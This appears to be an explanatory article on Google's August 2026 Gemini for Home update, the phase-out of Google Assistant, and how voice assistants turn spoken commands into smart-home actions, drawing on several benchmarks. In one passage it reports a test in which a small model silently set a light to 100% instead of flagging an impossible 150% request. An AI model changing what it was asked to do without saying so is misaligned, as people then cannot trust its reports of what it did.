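# The August 2026 Gemini for Home update and the complaints about broken features

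## The August 2026 update and the switch from Google Assistant

On 20 August 2026 Google announced an update to Gemini for Home, the voice assistant that is replacing Google Assistant on its smart speakers and displays. The update improved how the assistant finds music on Spotify, and let people set the exact colour temperature of their lights by voice and send a spoken message to the other speakers in the house in two steps rather than one. A day later TechRadar reported in *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out* that Reddit users thought Google had skipped the real faults: unreliable alarms, trouble setting up automations (rules that make devices act at a set time or in response to an event), and simple questions the assistant still could not answer.

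Google posted its notes on the update to its Google Home and Nest Help forum, and the phone-news site Droid Life reprinted them. Only three of the ten items concern the voice assistant; the other seven concern the Google Home phone app, its camera features and the paid subscription. As a result, coverage of the announcement differed a good deal. Android Authority's *Google Home now works better with a wider range of smart locks* (2026) covers locks and cameras but not Spotify, lights or broadcasts, while TechRadar led with the voice changes and gave the app one sentence.

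Someone complaining on 21 August may not have had the new version yet. Android Authority's reporter expected every change to be live on 20 August, but Droid Life described an update that Google was rolling out during that week, and Google warns in its release notes that some features take time to reach everyone. Most of the complaints, however, concerned things the update did not change. Google had listed improvements to alarms and timers in the previous update, on 5 August, according to Android Authority's *Google Home kicks off August with big app updates* (2026).

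### The voice assistant and the app

Gemini is Google's family of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. In its October 2025 launch post, Google used the name Gemini for Home for both the voice assistant replacing Google Assistant on speakers and displays and new features for cameras, doorbells and the Google Home app. People complaining in August 2026 mostly used the name in its usual sense, to mean the voice assistant.

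The Google Home app is separate software that people use on a phone to add devices, watch their cameras and write automations. It has its own Gemini feature, Ask Home, a search box where users can look for a camera clip, control several devices at once or describe an automation they want built.

Google releases updates to the Home app and the voice assistant on different schedules. According to the release notes, *What's new in Google Home* (Google, 2026), Google began offering Ask Home in the app in Germany on 17 March 2026 but did not launch the Gemini voice assistant there until 2 June. A household can therefore use Gemini in the app while its speaker still runs Google Assistant, and an improvement in the app does not mean the voice assistant has improved.

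Most of what people ask a speaker to do is free with Gemini for Home. Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists smart home control, music, alarms and timers, calendars, lists, reminders and general questions among the free features. Gemini Live, a mode for longer spoken conversations, requires a Google Home Premium subscription. Spoken searches of camera footage and the Home Brief, an evening summary of what the cameras recorded, require the subscription's more expensive Advanced plan. Alarms and simple questions, which both drew complaints in August, are therefore part of the free basic service.

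### A rollout by country and by invitation

Google first announced the assistant on 20 August 2025, exactly a year before the update, in its post *Gemini for Home*. The company promised to replace Google Assistant on existing speakers and displays "over time", with free and paid versions. On 28 October 2025, Google began giving selected existing users in the United States access to the voice assistant. It planned at that point to reach all users with compatible devices in participating markets by early 2026.

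The expansion abroad took somewhat longer. Google's release notes give these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Change in access to the voice assistant |
|---|---|
| 17 March | All of Canada, with support for Canadian French |
| 7 April | 16 more countries, among them the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Australia, and seven more languages |
| 27 May | All existing users in 19 countries may opt in, except those with Google Workspace or supervised child accounts |
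| 2 June | First invitations in Germany |

Google gave no starting date for Mexico in those notes, but its country count implies a launch before 27 May. Google was counting 19 countries by then, and the United States, Canada and the 16 countries added in April account for 18. Germany became the 20th, and Google's help page still listed 20 countries and ten languages in August. The page includes Finland but not Finnish, so Finnish households have to speak to the assistant in one of the ten supported languages.

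In a question-and-answer post of 28 October 2025, Google (2025) promised that Gemini for Home would work on every speaker and display it had made since 2016, though Gemini Live was to run on only four of those models. By August 2026, Google's help page listed seven models with the complete assistant, including the first-generation Nest Hub and Home Mini. It said that the oldest devices and speakers from other manufacturers would get most features but not Gemini Live.

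Throughout this period Google has described the voice assistant as being in "early access", an opt-in stage before general release. A user signs up in the settings of the Google Home app, waits for a notification, then accepts the switch and chooses a voice. Public Preview is a separate programme in which Google tests new versions of the app itself. Google also applied the early access label to the three voice changes of 20 August. By Google's definition, then, the people complaining had agreed to try an unfinished product.

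Once a household switches to Gemini for Home, Google does not allow it to return to Google Assistant. The switch applies to the whole home, so if one person accepts it on a phone, every compatible speaker and display changes over for everyone who lives there. Any compatible device they buy later will also use Gemini for Home, and a device that is incompatible today will switch automatically if Google adds support for it.

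A family whose morning alarm becomes unreliable after the switch can therefore do little except wait for a fix, do without the alarm, or buy another company's speaker. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who planned to create a new home in the app and go back to Google Assistant from there if things went badly. Google's help page does not offer this option. The user ended up liking Gemini and never tested the plan.

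Households that had not switched by August 2026 could keep Google Assistant, because Google had not made Gemini compulsory on home devices. But Steele points out that Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and again in 2025, and interprets the second round as a push to move devices to Gemini. Several of the Reddit users Steele quotes suspect Google of weakening Assistant on purpose to make Gemini look better, but they offer no evidence of intent.

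### Two retirement dates

Google has separate plans for ending Assistant on phones and in the home, with dates about eleven months apart. TechRadar reported that Assistant would shut down permanently on Android phones and Wear OS watches on 4 September 2026, and added that the same went for smart home devices. The writer may have meant only that Assistant would eventually go from both, but a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it would stop working on speakers in two weeks.

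The September date comes from an email that Google sent to Assistant users at the start of August, which Search Engine Roundtable reprinted in *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026). Google wrote that it would begin removing Assistant on 4 September and that the process might take a few weeks. The change covered phones and tablets, along with paired watches, headphones, and cars that run Android Auto from a phone. Cars with Google's software built in kept Assistant. For speakers, displays and Google TV devices, Google referred readers to its "separate plans". *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (Sharma, 2026) explained that people could also keep using Assistant for the time being if their phones fell short of Gemini's minimum requirements or if Gemini was not available in their region.

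Google first planned to finish replacing Assistant on phones by the end of 2025 and then extended the deadline into 2026, according to Li, in *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*. For a while Google told users on a help page that Assistant would remain available until March 2026, but it did not remove Assistant then. Google did keep to the September date, and by 28 September the removal was reaching phones widely, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*. A day later Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could no longer find the option to switch back on any of three phones from different makers.

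Google did not give a date for ending Assistant on home devices until November 2026. Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, quoted the company's forum post on 20 November, in which Google said it was "retiring Google Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027". The people who complained in August 2026 therefore did not know that the old assistant would last almost another year on speakers that had not yet switched.

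That date has not changed so far. Walker (2026) repeated it in *Poll* on 24 November, and Grush (2026) still gave August 2027 as the deadline in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* on 3 December. Two weeks is too short to show whether the date will hold. Another extension would not be very surprising given what happened with phones, though Google has not suggested one.

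It is less certain how well the oldest speakers will work after the deadline. Grush describes the choice as upgrading to Gemini or moving to newer hardware. Schenck quotes Google as saying that Gemini will be available across all devices, which is consistent with its October 2025 promise. Schenck still expects some trouble with older models, and notes that Google intends to publish more details before August.

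### The other half of the update

In the same November forum post, Google announced that it would close the Nest app, its older phone app for Nest thermostats and cameras. Walker reports that the app closes on 25 January 2027. Google has been moving those devices to the Google Home app, which makes the seven less noticed items of 20 August more important than they looked, at least for people with a Nest thermostat.

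The largest of them concerned what Google calls European-style smart locks. Android Authority identifies these as mortise locks, which have both a bolt and a latch (the catch that holds a closed door in its frame). Some smart models can operate the two separately, and the app now lets users control each on compatible locks. It also shows the state of both. For example, "Unlocked and latched" means the bolt is open but the latch still holds the door.

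Google said that the app, voice commands and Nest devices would now always use a person's preferred temperature unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit, which users can choose in the app's settings. Of the app changes in the update, only this one also affected the voice assistant. Google had already reported fixing mismatched units on smart displays in November 2025, improving detection of local weather units in March 2026, and making units in spoken and displayed forecasts more accurate in June. These may have been similar but separate faults, though four announcements in nine months suggest that the problem was harder to fix than any single announcement implied. Android Authority's reporter, who uses Fahrenheit, had never seen the wrong unit, so the problem may have affected only some homes.

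Google's other temperature fix was for iPhones, where the app's thermostat screens had been rounding half-degree settings down to whole numbers. Someone who chose 76.5°F would see 76.

Google fixed an Android bug that could keep live camera video at a blurry 360p instead of letting it switch to high definition automatically. On iPhones, it fixed the most common camera-related crashes. It also kept the settings and exit buttons on screen when a camera goes offline, so users can troubleshoot or leave the page.

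The last item was an in-app alert that appears when a Google Home Premium payment fails. Since April, Google had been pausing subscriptions with payment problems instead of ending them. The alert lets customers update their card details before they lose their camera history.

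## How a spoken command becomes an action, and where it fails

When someone says, "Hey Google, turn off the kitchen lights," the smart speaker has to detect the wake phrase ("Hey Google"), determine when the person has finished talking and work out the words. The assistant then has to identify the type of request, find the right lights among the home's devices, send them an instruction and reply. A fault at any step looks much the same to the user, who sees the lights stay on or something else turn off.

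Google's release notes describe the faults and the company's changes but give little detail about the system's design. The sequence given here is therefore partly inferred from the faults Google has fixed and from how voice assistants usually work. Google may combine some steps. For example, some newer models process sound directly and need no separate transcript.

Small errors add up over the seven steps. If each step worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, about 93% of commands would succeed, and roughly one in 15 would fail. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how an assistant can be good at every step and still fail often enough to annoy people who use it all day.

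### Hearing the command

The wake phrase lets a smart speaker ignore most household conversation. In April 2026 Google launched Continued Conversation, an optional setting that keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after each reply, so someone can follow "turn off the kitchen lights" with "and the hall" without repeating "Hey Google". During those seconds the assistant has to distinguish a command from a remark to another person in the room. Google launched the feature with what it described as smarter "side-talk" detection, and a week later it said that Gemini could use context to ignore irrelevant speech.

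Google announced another improvement in handling background speech in June. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) reported a fix in late October for a fault that made Gemini say it had misunderstood commands nobody had given. The assistant could have mistaken a television or a nearby conversation for a request, though Google may have found a different cause.

Judging when a person has finished speaking is difficult because people pause mid-sentence. If the assistant stops listening too early, it may get only "turn off the kitchen", but if it waits too long, every command feels slow. Google reduced premature cut-offs on 2 March 2026. On 13 April it began to account for how fast a person is talking, since a gap that ends a fast talker's sentence may be an ordinary pause for a slow one. Google also advertises speech recognition on its store page that copes when people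 "pause or stumble", but it doesn't say how often this works.

Words are harder to recognise when other people are talking. Oberoi (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms*, that Google had improved how the assistant filters out background conversation during a command. The same update was meant to reduce misunderstandings in multilingual homes.

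A language model can guess what a person meant from a poor transcript, which gives it some advantage over a strict phrase matcher but also means it can guess wrongly. If the words come through as "turn off the kitten lights", the model can use the list of devices to work out that the person meant the kitchen, whereas a phrase matcher would look for a room called "kitten" and find nothing.

### Choosing the request and the device

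"Turn off the kitchen lights" is easy to classify as a smart home command, but "stop" is much harder. The person may want to end the music, silence an alarm, interrupt a long answer or finish the conversation, and the assistant has to work out which from what is happening at the time.

Google has changed how it handles the word "stop" several times. Since 27 May, saying "stop" while Gemini talks over music should silence the answer and leave the music playing. *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that in October Google worked on more natural ways to end a conversation. A different bug persisted into November. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Gemini telling people that nothing was playing when they asked it to stop their music.

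The assistant also has to recognise phrases that people have made up to start their own automations, such as "Party time" or "I'm home". Google made such phrases more reliable on 2 March, and on 28 April it said that other smart home commands should no longer interfere with them. If Gemini misclassifies a request, it can also send a song title to the wrong place or refuse something it is able to do.

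Google has given more detail about how the assistant finds a device. Its 2 March changes included these:

- "Turn off all the lights" applies only to the current home, for people who have more than one.
- "Turn off the kitchen" affects only the lights there. Before the change it could evidently switch off other things too, which made an early cut-off more of a nuisance.
- Devices that nobody has assigned to a room no longer get swept into general requests about a room.
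- A lamp named "Table Glow" counts as a light, because the assistant can check the type of device in the manufacturer's data.

On 31 March Google also said that Gemini had become much better at telling a "lamp" from a "light". These fixes show that the assistant uses a record of the home, with device names, types and rooms, as well as the person's words. They don't show whether the language model picks the device itself or sends the words to a separate program that looks it up.

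Sometimes the record doesn't show which device a command refers to. If a kitchen has two lamps, "turn off the lamp" could mean either one. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) tested three small versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 in an imaginary home with one light in the living room and another on the balcony. Told to "turn off the light", all three models switched off the living room light without asking.

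In November, Google changed Gemini so that it can ask a follow-up question when several devices match a request, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*. This should prevent some wrong guesses, but it makes the exchange longer. Someone who says "turn off the lamp" every night and always means the same one may not consider the question an improvement unless the assistant saves the answer.

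### Sending the instruction and replying

Once the assistant has chosen the kitchen lights, it has to send an instruction in the exact form they accept. Device makers provide an application programming interface, or API, which is a fixed set of instructions that other software may use. A typical instruction names the device, the action and sometimes a value, such as 40% brightness. For many products, the instruction travels over the internet to the maker's servers and then back to the home.

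Some commands therefore fail because of a bad connection, even when Gemini understands them. Google wrote in April that hidden connection errors often cause "offline" messages and slow responses, and it gave device makers a web page, Google Home Vitals, where they can monitor their own connections. Users have no easy way to tell a bad connection from a misunderstood command.

Commands can take a shorter route through Matter, a common standard for smart home devices from different makers that lets a hub in the house control them directly. In October 2026, Oberoi reported that compatible Matter devices, including Philips Hue lights, should respond faster and more reliably through Google's hubs. Google had started testing local control of Matter lights, plugs and switches in its Android app in November 2025, when it said the change could make responses up to twice as fast.

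The last step is the reply, which Google has also tried to shorten. Since 17 March Gemini should say "Alarm set for 9 AM" instead of "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM". The September update fixed a more serious problem, in which one error during a conversation could leave Gemini answering "I didn't understand" to every later request. This may have happened because Gemini treated its own failed reply as part of the conversation it had to continue.

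### Fixed commands and free interpretation

The older assistants worked more rigidly. Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), a repost of an article by Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge, quotes Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, who calls them "template matchers". They listened for a keyword and then for a few particular words after it, such as the name of a device or room after "turn off". They responded to the same words in the same way every time, but they could fail if someone said "it's too bright in here".

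Riedl's description simplifies the history a little. In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) say that Google Assistant and the original Alexa used advanced language processing to handle a variety of instructions, though they agree that ambiguous or complex requests remained difficult. Google has called the old Assistant a "transactional tool".

A language model can interpret phrases that nobody listed in advance. It usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different results on different days. Riedl thinks this randomness can cause the newer assistants to misread basic commands. The model then has to turn its interpretation into an exact API instruction. The old system had a ready-made instruction for each template, but a language model may have to write one itself and can make a mistake in doing so.

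Masood and colleagues found both kinds of error with their small models. When asked to set a balcony light to 150%, the models should have reported an error. The smallest sent the value 150, which is impossible. A larger one sent 120 and put a colon where the instruction needed a full stop. The largest set the light to 100% without reporting the change, which would have worked but was not what the person said.

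More worryingly, when asked to "secure the front door", the largest of the three models wrote an instruction to unlock the door and then another to lock it. All three are far smaller than the models Google uses, so these examples illustrate the types of mistake but can't be used to estimate how often Gemini makes them.

Google could reduce the randomness. Riedl says a company could make a model that was never random, but it would be worse at conversation and bedtime stories, which Google also advertises. In December 2025, Google was running two systems to deal with this. Anish Kattukaran, head of product for Google Home and Nest, told Tuohy that a more tightly constrained Gemini controlled the home while Gemini Live handled free conversation, and that Google hoped Live would eventually run everything. Google has not explained what the constraints are.

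Kattukaran had explained two months earlier why Google accepted these difficulties. He told Android Authority in *How Google plans to fix its smart home mess* (2025) that Google could have kept putting "band-aid" fixes on decade-old technology, and that many existing users would have been happy with that. Google chose to replace it because it expected language models to allow more natural commands and more useful features.

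Amazon made a similar choice with Alexa+, which it began releasing in March 2025, and had similar problems. Tuohy had a routine that told a coffee machine to make a cup. After the upgrade, Alexa+ often failed to run it and gave a different reason almost every time. Yet it adjusted both the lights and the thermostat in response to "I want it dimmer in here and warmer". The coffee routine needed an exact match with something Tuohy had already set up, which suited the old design. The other request required the assistant to work out two devices and two settings from a description of how the room felt.

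Gizmodo also reported many complaints on Reddit about slow and inaccurate responses from Alexa+, and its reviewer was no more impressed with Gemini for Home after using it for a couple of months. But the older assistants were less dependable than people sometimes remember. Gizmodo says users made the same complaints before the switch to generative AI, and a Consumer Reports writer found the original Alexa so buggy in recent years that they started moving their home to another system.

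### What tests of language models have found

Tuohy also interviewed Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who expects that language models will never be as accurate at basic control as the older technology. The best evidence on this, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, partly suggests otherwise.

In *MiCU*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on about 9,000 commands from Xiaomi's users, for which people had marked the correct responses. One system used hand-written rules that matched the names of devices, rooms and properties. Others were general language models given instructions and a few worked examples. The last was MiCU, a small language model the team trained specifically on smart home commands. Overall, the rules were right 66.3% of the time, the general model DeepSeek-R1 73.1% and MiCU 94.6%.

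The results for choosing the correct action, with the device's full description available, varied a lot between devices:

| Device | Fixed rules | Best general model | MiCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 73.0% | 50.8% | 87.0% |
| Switches | 57.0% | 41.3% | 83.2% |
| Sockets | 60.9% | 62.1% | 80.5% |
| Air conditioners | 30.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |

On lights, the rules beat every general model by more than 20 percentage points, which fits the common complaint that a clever new assistant is worse at turning on a lamp. On air conditioners, the general models beat the rules, perhaps because the many modes and settings make it hard to write rules for everything people might say. MiCU beat both on all four devices, so a language model can be good at simple control, though it seems to need training for it.

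It is unclear whether Gemini has had similar training. Google says it has tuned its models to make fewer mistakes with musicians' names, and it has mentioned other "model updates" without describing them.

These results can be reconciled with Jain's view. Tuohy found the old assistants dependable for people who used precise wording, but Xiaomi's test used the wording people actually chose. Someone who has spent years learning the exact way to say "kitchen lights" loses the benefit of that skill when the assistant changes. A relative who never learned the names may find that the assistant works for the first time.

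Xiaomi also tested MiCU on live requests for a week, with MiCU handling half the traffic and the old rules handling the rest. Users corrected 2.59% of MiCU's actions and 4.16% of the rules' actions. Expert reviewers then checked 570 difficult sessions from each system and judged MiCU right 78.3% of the time and the rules right 47.1%.

The system failed more than half of the difficult requests, but users rarely corrected it overall, presumably because most commands were easy, although some people may not have bothered to correct it. People who mainly ask for easy things would have had little to gain from a better model, but they would still notice any new mistake it made. Xiaomi was testing its own product and had trained it on its own users' requests, so another company might not get such good results.

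*SMH-Bench* (2026), from researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 language models, including one closer to the model in Google's speakers, on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. The simulator checked whether the right devices, and only those, had changed. In one version, the model received a summary of the whole home and had to answer at once. In the other, it worked as an agent that could look up devices, try actions and see what happened.

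Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as an agent, had the highest average score, 85.2%. It completed 94% of the 150 simple control tasks. Some of these were deliberately worded in a casual or untidy way, so ordinary requests might go better. At a 6% failure rate, a household that gave ten commands a day would see about four failures a week. The model's lowest score was 64%, for setting up actions to run later or in response to an event.

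On vague requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.7% when it had to answer immediately and 92% when it worked as an agent. Part of the gain came from checking the state of the home, so the effect of clarifying questions alone is unclear. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that Google's November change will be useful. Every model that Midea's team compared across home sizes did worse in larger homes, which have more rooms and devices to confuse. A demonstration with three lights may therefore go better than daily use in a house with fifty.

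SMH-Bench did not test Gemini for Home. Google upgraded the voice assistant to Gemini 3.1 on 5 May 2026 but did not say whether this was Pro or the smaller Flash version, which scored 86.7% on simple control as an agent. Google's product also has its own instructions and device records and must work with real microphones and internet connections, so its success rate could be higher or lower.

Scores from a year earlier were much lower. Li and colleagues built 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices in each, and wrote more than 170,000 instructions for them. Some asked for impossible things, such as switching on a device the home did not have. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, correctly carried out 46.7% of possible requests for a single device, and 74.3% when the prompt included four examples.

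With those examples, GPT-4o completed 45.7% of possible requests that involved several devices. The test counted a request as a success only if every part was right, so this is roughly what one would expect from the single-device score of 74.3%. The requests involved three devices on average, and three attempts at that rate would all succeed about 41% of the time.

In HomeBench's most quoted result, GPT-4o scored 0% on requests for several impossible actions at once when the prompt included no examples. With four examples it scored 61.9%, so much of the failure came from the prompt not showing what answer the test expected. The test included only 97 requests of this type, and all the models tested are now old.

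Masood and colleagues propose avoiding some of these errors by not letting the model write instructions. Their system, Trail, splits a request into separate commands where necessary and, for each one, has a model choose a room, a device in that room and an action for that device. Trail then works out any value, such as a brightness. Because the model can select only from things that exist, it cannot name an air conditioner that isn't there or misplace a colon.

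Choosing the room first, then the device, then the action also keeps each choice small. A home with six rooms, five devices in each and four actions per device has 120 combinations, but Trail has to compare only 6 + 5 + 4, or 15, options.

Trail also estimates how sure it is. It multiplies the probabilities the model gives to the chosen room, device and action:

confidence = P(room) × P(device, given the room) × P(action, given both)

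If each probability is 0.9, the total confidence is about 0.73. Trail refuses the request if the total is below a threshold. A higher threshold prevents more wrong actions but also makes the system refuse more requests it could have carried out, which is a familiar complaint about Gemini.

On a test that changed the home and how the system describes it, Trail got 85.3% right, compared with 69.8% for a model of similar size that the team had trained to write instructions freely. On more ordinary requests, Trail came within four points of the best alternative. It can still misinterpret people. When the room was at 21°C and someone asked to make it "a bit warmer", Trail set the thermostat to 26°C.

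### Combined requests and lost context

Google has put a lot of work into letting people ask for several things at once. The assistant has to divide such a request in the right places and find a device or service for each part. It also has to fill in words that people leave out, as in "dim the kitchen lights and the hall", where "the hall" means the hall lights. A system of fixed phrases would need a rule for each way of joining commands, so language models have an advantage here.

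In March Google said Gemini could handle several alarm and timer commands together, such as cancelling one timer and setting another. The Gemini 3.1 upgrade in May was supposed to let people combine more complicated tasks. Google's example was adding the ingredients for paella to a shopping list and ticking the spices off a separate pantry list. Google said the new model could also handle multi-step requests for calendars, reminders and smart home devices, and that everyone in early access already had it.

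Three weeks later Google extended this to "an even broader selection of actions", and gave the example of a single request that closes the blinds, turns down the lights, starts a podcast and sets a timer for 20 minutes. But on 2 September it announced again that people could combine media with other commands. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*, described this as removing a limitation. Either the May version worked for only some media requests, or it did not work reliably enough.

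A combined request is convenient, but if only part of it works, people may have trouble finding out what happened. If the lights dim and the podcast starts, it may be 20 minutes before anyone notices that the timer wasn't set. Saying the commands separately takes longer but makes a failure easier to notice.

A command can also depend on an earlier one. If someone says "turn off the living room lights" and then "turn them back on", the assistant has to remember which lights "them" refers to. In November, Keverenge reported that Google had fixed a bug in which Gemini occasionally lost this context and could not turn the lights back on shortly after turning them off.

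Gemini can also make the opposite mistake and connect two unrelated requests, so it may apply a request about the hall to the kitchen. In April Google said it had improved how Gemini distinguishes a new command from a follow-up, which should have reduced unnecessary questions. If Gemini treats too many commands as new, though, it can't connect "them" in "turn them back on" to the earlier request.

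Giving a model the previous conversation is not always enough for it to work out what a request refers to. Masood and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated conversations, in which some requests depended on what people had said earlier. The model they had trained to write instructions resolved 42.5% of those requests when given the conversation history. Trail, which looks up what it needs in a separate record, resolved 75.6%. The record holds the last device used, nicknames such as "the front light" and people's preferred settings.

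Larger models do better with conversation history. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 88.5% of the SMH-Bench tasks that continued or changed an earlier request, but still failed about one in nine. Google has not disclosed how Gemini for Home remembers devices or what caused the November bug.

### How much faster Gemini has become

A command can go through every stage correctly and still take too long. Google has announced improvements in latency, the delay between the end of a command and the response, in almost every month of updates since March 2026, but has given few figures.

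On 17 March Google said that everyday commands such as "Turn on the lights" should be up to 40% faster. According to Android Central's *Hop to it*, Kattukaran wrote on X that response times had fallen by about 30% to 40% and that error rates had also fallen "significantly across the board". The article gives no error rates from before or after the change. One person replying to the post described waiting 10 to 15 seconds for the lights to turn off. A 40% reduction would still leave that person waiting six to nine seconds.

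The second figure came on 28 April, when Google said that controlling lights or plugs could be up to 1.5 seconds faster in English, French and Spanish. CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026) noted that nobody had an exact figure for the original delay. Google's figure implies only that some commands had taken longer than 1.5 seconds.

Google's two claims can't be combined into a total without knowing how long commands took originally. If a command took five seconds at the beginning of March, a 40% cut would bring it down to three seconds, and a further saving of 1.5 seconds would bring it down to 1.5. But both figures are maximums, so another command might have become only slightly faster even if Google's claims are true.

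CE Pro suspected, but could not confirm, that Gemini was slow for the same reason chatbots can take several seconds to answer a complicated question. Google explained in April that it had streamlined how it recognises device commands and processes "home layouts".

Xiaomi's experience suggests why the layout could matter. Han and colleagues found that descriptions of devices and their possible actions made up 94% of the background information they gave their model with each command. They replaced these with short codes the model had learned, which cut the text by 31.9% and let the system handle 13.5% more requests per second, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Google may have done something similar, but it has not said so.

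The live version of MiCU took an average of 0.173 seconds to interpret a command, and 95% of commands took no more than 0.263 seconds. These times cover only interpretation, so they can't be compared with the whole wait that Google's customers experience, but they show that a language model can interpret a smart home command without a delay of several seconds. Xiaomi's model is much smaller than the leading general models and has a much narrower job than Gemini, which also has to answer questions about subjects such as dog food and the stock market.

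Google called Gemini 3.1 a "time-saving" upgrade mainly because one request could replace several, which does not mean that it responds faster to a simple command like "turn off the kitchen lights". Handling harder requests may even slow replies. In April Google gave Gemini "more thinking capabilities" for notes and lists so that it could handle harder requests, and in June it announced that it had reduced the lag for notes and lists. It is reasonable to guess that the extra thinking caused the lag, though Google did not say so.

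Google further improved device commands and alarms in May, and a broad set of common home, media, alarm and timer requests at the end of September. On 12 November Keverenge reported faster timers, alarms and broadcasts. On 25 November Google confirmed that its latest speed improvements for common smart home commands had reached everyone in early access. Some users were reporting quicker replies by then, but Google gave no figure for the November update, though it had given figures in March and April.

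## What changed for Spotify, lights and broadcasts

Of the three voice changes of 20 August, only the one for Spotify was clearly a repair. The other two gave people new ways to set their lights and send a broadcast, so both could work perfectly and still not fix a household's existing faults. The three changes had little to do with speed.

### Finding music on Spotify

Before the update, Gemini had difficulty with requests for personal playlists, according to T3's *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*. Google said on 20 August that it had improved how the assistant recognises the songs, artists and playlists people ask for on Spotify. In the notes that Droid Life reprinted, the company promised "higher success" but gave no success rates for before or after the update. Its sample command was "Hey Google, play my Liked songs on Spotify."

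Liked Songs is Spotify's list of every song a person has saved, so two people who ask the same kitchen speaker for it should hear different music. To handle the sample request, the assistant has to work out whose account to use, reach that account and have permission to look inside it. A request for "Skyfall" by Adele is much simpler because the song is the same for everybody.

Google requires people to turn on Personal Results, the setting that lets the assistant use their own data, before it will play Liked Songs or a personal playlist. Android Authority's *Gemini for Home sharpens Spotify control, lighting tweaks, and message broadcasts* (2026) mentions this condition, as does T3. Droid Life's copy of the notes has an asterisk after the sample command but no footnote, so some of its readers probably tried the command without knowing about the setting. Google's sample command won't work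 for someone who has left Personal Results off, perhaps because guests use the speaker, and they may think Gemini has misheard them.

### Why a private playlist is hard to match

Many people ask for popular songs, so a company can collect many examples of how they pronounce a title or get it slightly wrong. Popularity also helps the assistant choose between two similar titles. A private playlist may have only one listener, and its name can be a joke, a nickname or a mixture of two languages. Speech recognition tends to turn unusual words into familiar ones, and the assistant then searches for a name the person never said.

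Ordinary names cause a different problem. The assistant will probably hear a playlist name like "Workout" correctly, but Spotify has many public playlists with that or a similar name, and a search that favours popular results would put those first. The best clue is the word "my" in "play my Workout playlist", which should make the assistant search the user's own library before the public catalogue.

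TedTheDev, a user of Google's support forum, reported this problem in *Re: Nest Hub and Spotify issues*. An automation had started a Spotify playlist on a television every morning through a Chromecast, Google's streaming device, but it stopped working after more than a month. The user could still play Spotify on a Nest Hub and start it on the television with the remote control. A spoken command also started Spotify on the television, but it always played the last playlist used, regardless of which one the user named.

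One morning the automation did start Spotify, but it searched for a public playlist that had only one of the two words in the name of the user's own playlist. Probably the search never covered the user's library, or Gemini dropped a word from the name before searching. Loose matching is less likely, because a search that included both playlists should have preferred the user's, which matched both words. Gemini can't have misheard the name, because the user had typed it exactly into the automation.

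The post can't show whether the August update worked, because it was almost certainly written before the update. TedTheDev was using version 4.10 of the Google Home app, and Google had reached version 4.8 by 2 February 2026 and 4.12 by 17 March. The post also describes only one person's experience with a command in an automation, which may be processed differently from a spoken command.

TedTheDev also found that commands that worked aloud failed when typed into the automation. A Google support specialist asked for details of the devices and suggested sending the music to the television by hand in the meantime. After several attempts, the user found a wording that worked at least some of the time. They had also asked Google for an "expert mode" that would send a command to the old system instead of Gemini.

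Google addressed the difference between typed and spoken commands on 30 September. Gemini now interprets the written commands in a routine as if someone had spoken them, according to a Google note reprinted in *Google Home Gets 20+ Improvements in Big Update* (Kellen, 2026). This applies when a person starts the routine by voice or sets it to play on a particular speaker or display. TedTheDev's music was going to a television, so it isn't clear that the change would have covered this case.

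### The longer run of music fixes

The Spotify change came in the middle of a long series of announcements about music. The table leaves out changes that concerned only video.

| Date | What Google announced |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | Newly released songs play more reliably |
| 13 April | Better recognition of personal playlists, fewer wrong artists, quicker response to "pause" |
| 27 May | Apple Music works again, and Gemini less often says wrongly that it can't play music |
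| 8 June | Better understanding of media requests, including casual ones about volume |
| Late June | Better shuffling, and more accurate requests on Spotify and YouTube |
| 5 August | A brief Spotify outage in late July is over |
| 20 August | Better recognition of songs, artists and playlists on Spotify |
| 2 September | Gemini understands a wider range of media commands |
| 30 September | Faster responses to common media commands |
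| 29 October | Better handling of requests to move music or change the volume in another room |
| 12 November | Sleep timers for music respond faster, and Gemini no longer fails to set some of them |
| 25 November | Gemini no longer says that nothing is playing when something is, and music moves between devices more consistently |

The March fix for new songs concerned an expected weakness of language models. Their training text ends at a certain date, so it doesn't include the titles of songs released later. A model that relies on that text may replace a new title with an older song's. The remedy is to check the request against an up-to-date catalogue, though Google did not say that it made this change.

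Google had made a very similar promise in April. It said that Gemini was better at identifying personal playlists, even when people got the name slightly wrong or the room was a bit noisy, and that it chose the wrong artist less often. Google did not limit the April change to one music service, so the simpler explanation for the August update is that the earlier change had not worked well enough. The April change may instead have mainly helped people who used YouTube Music, leaving Spotify users to wait until August. One of Google's sample commands in April was "Play my Liked Music", YouTube Music's name for its list of saved songs.

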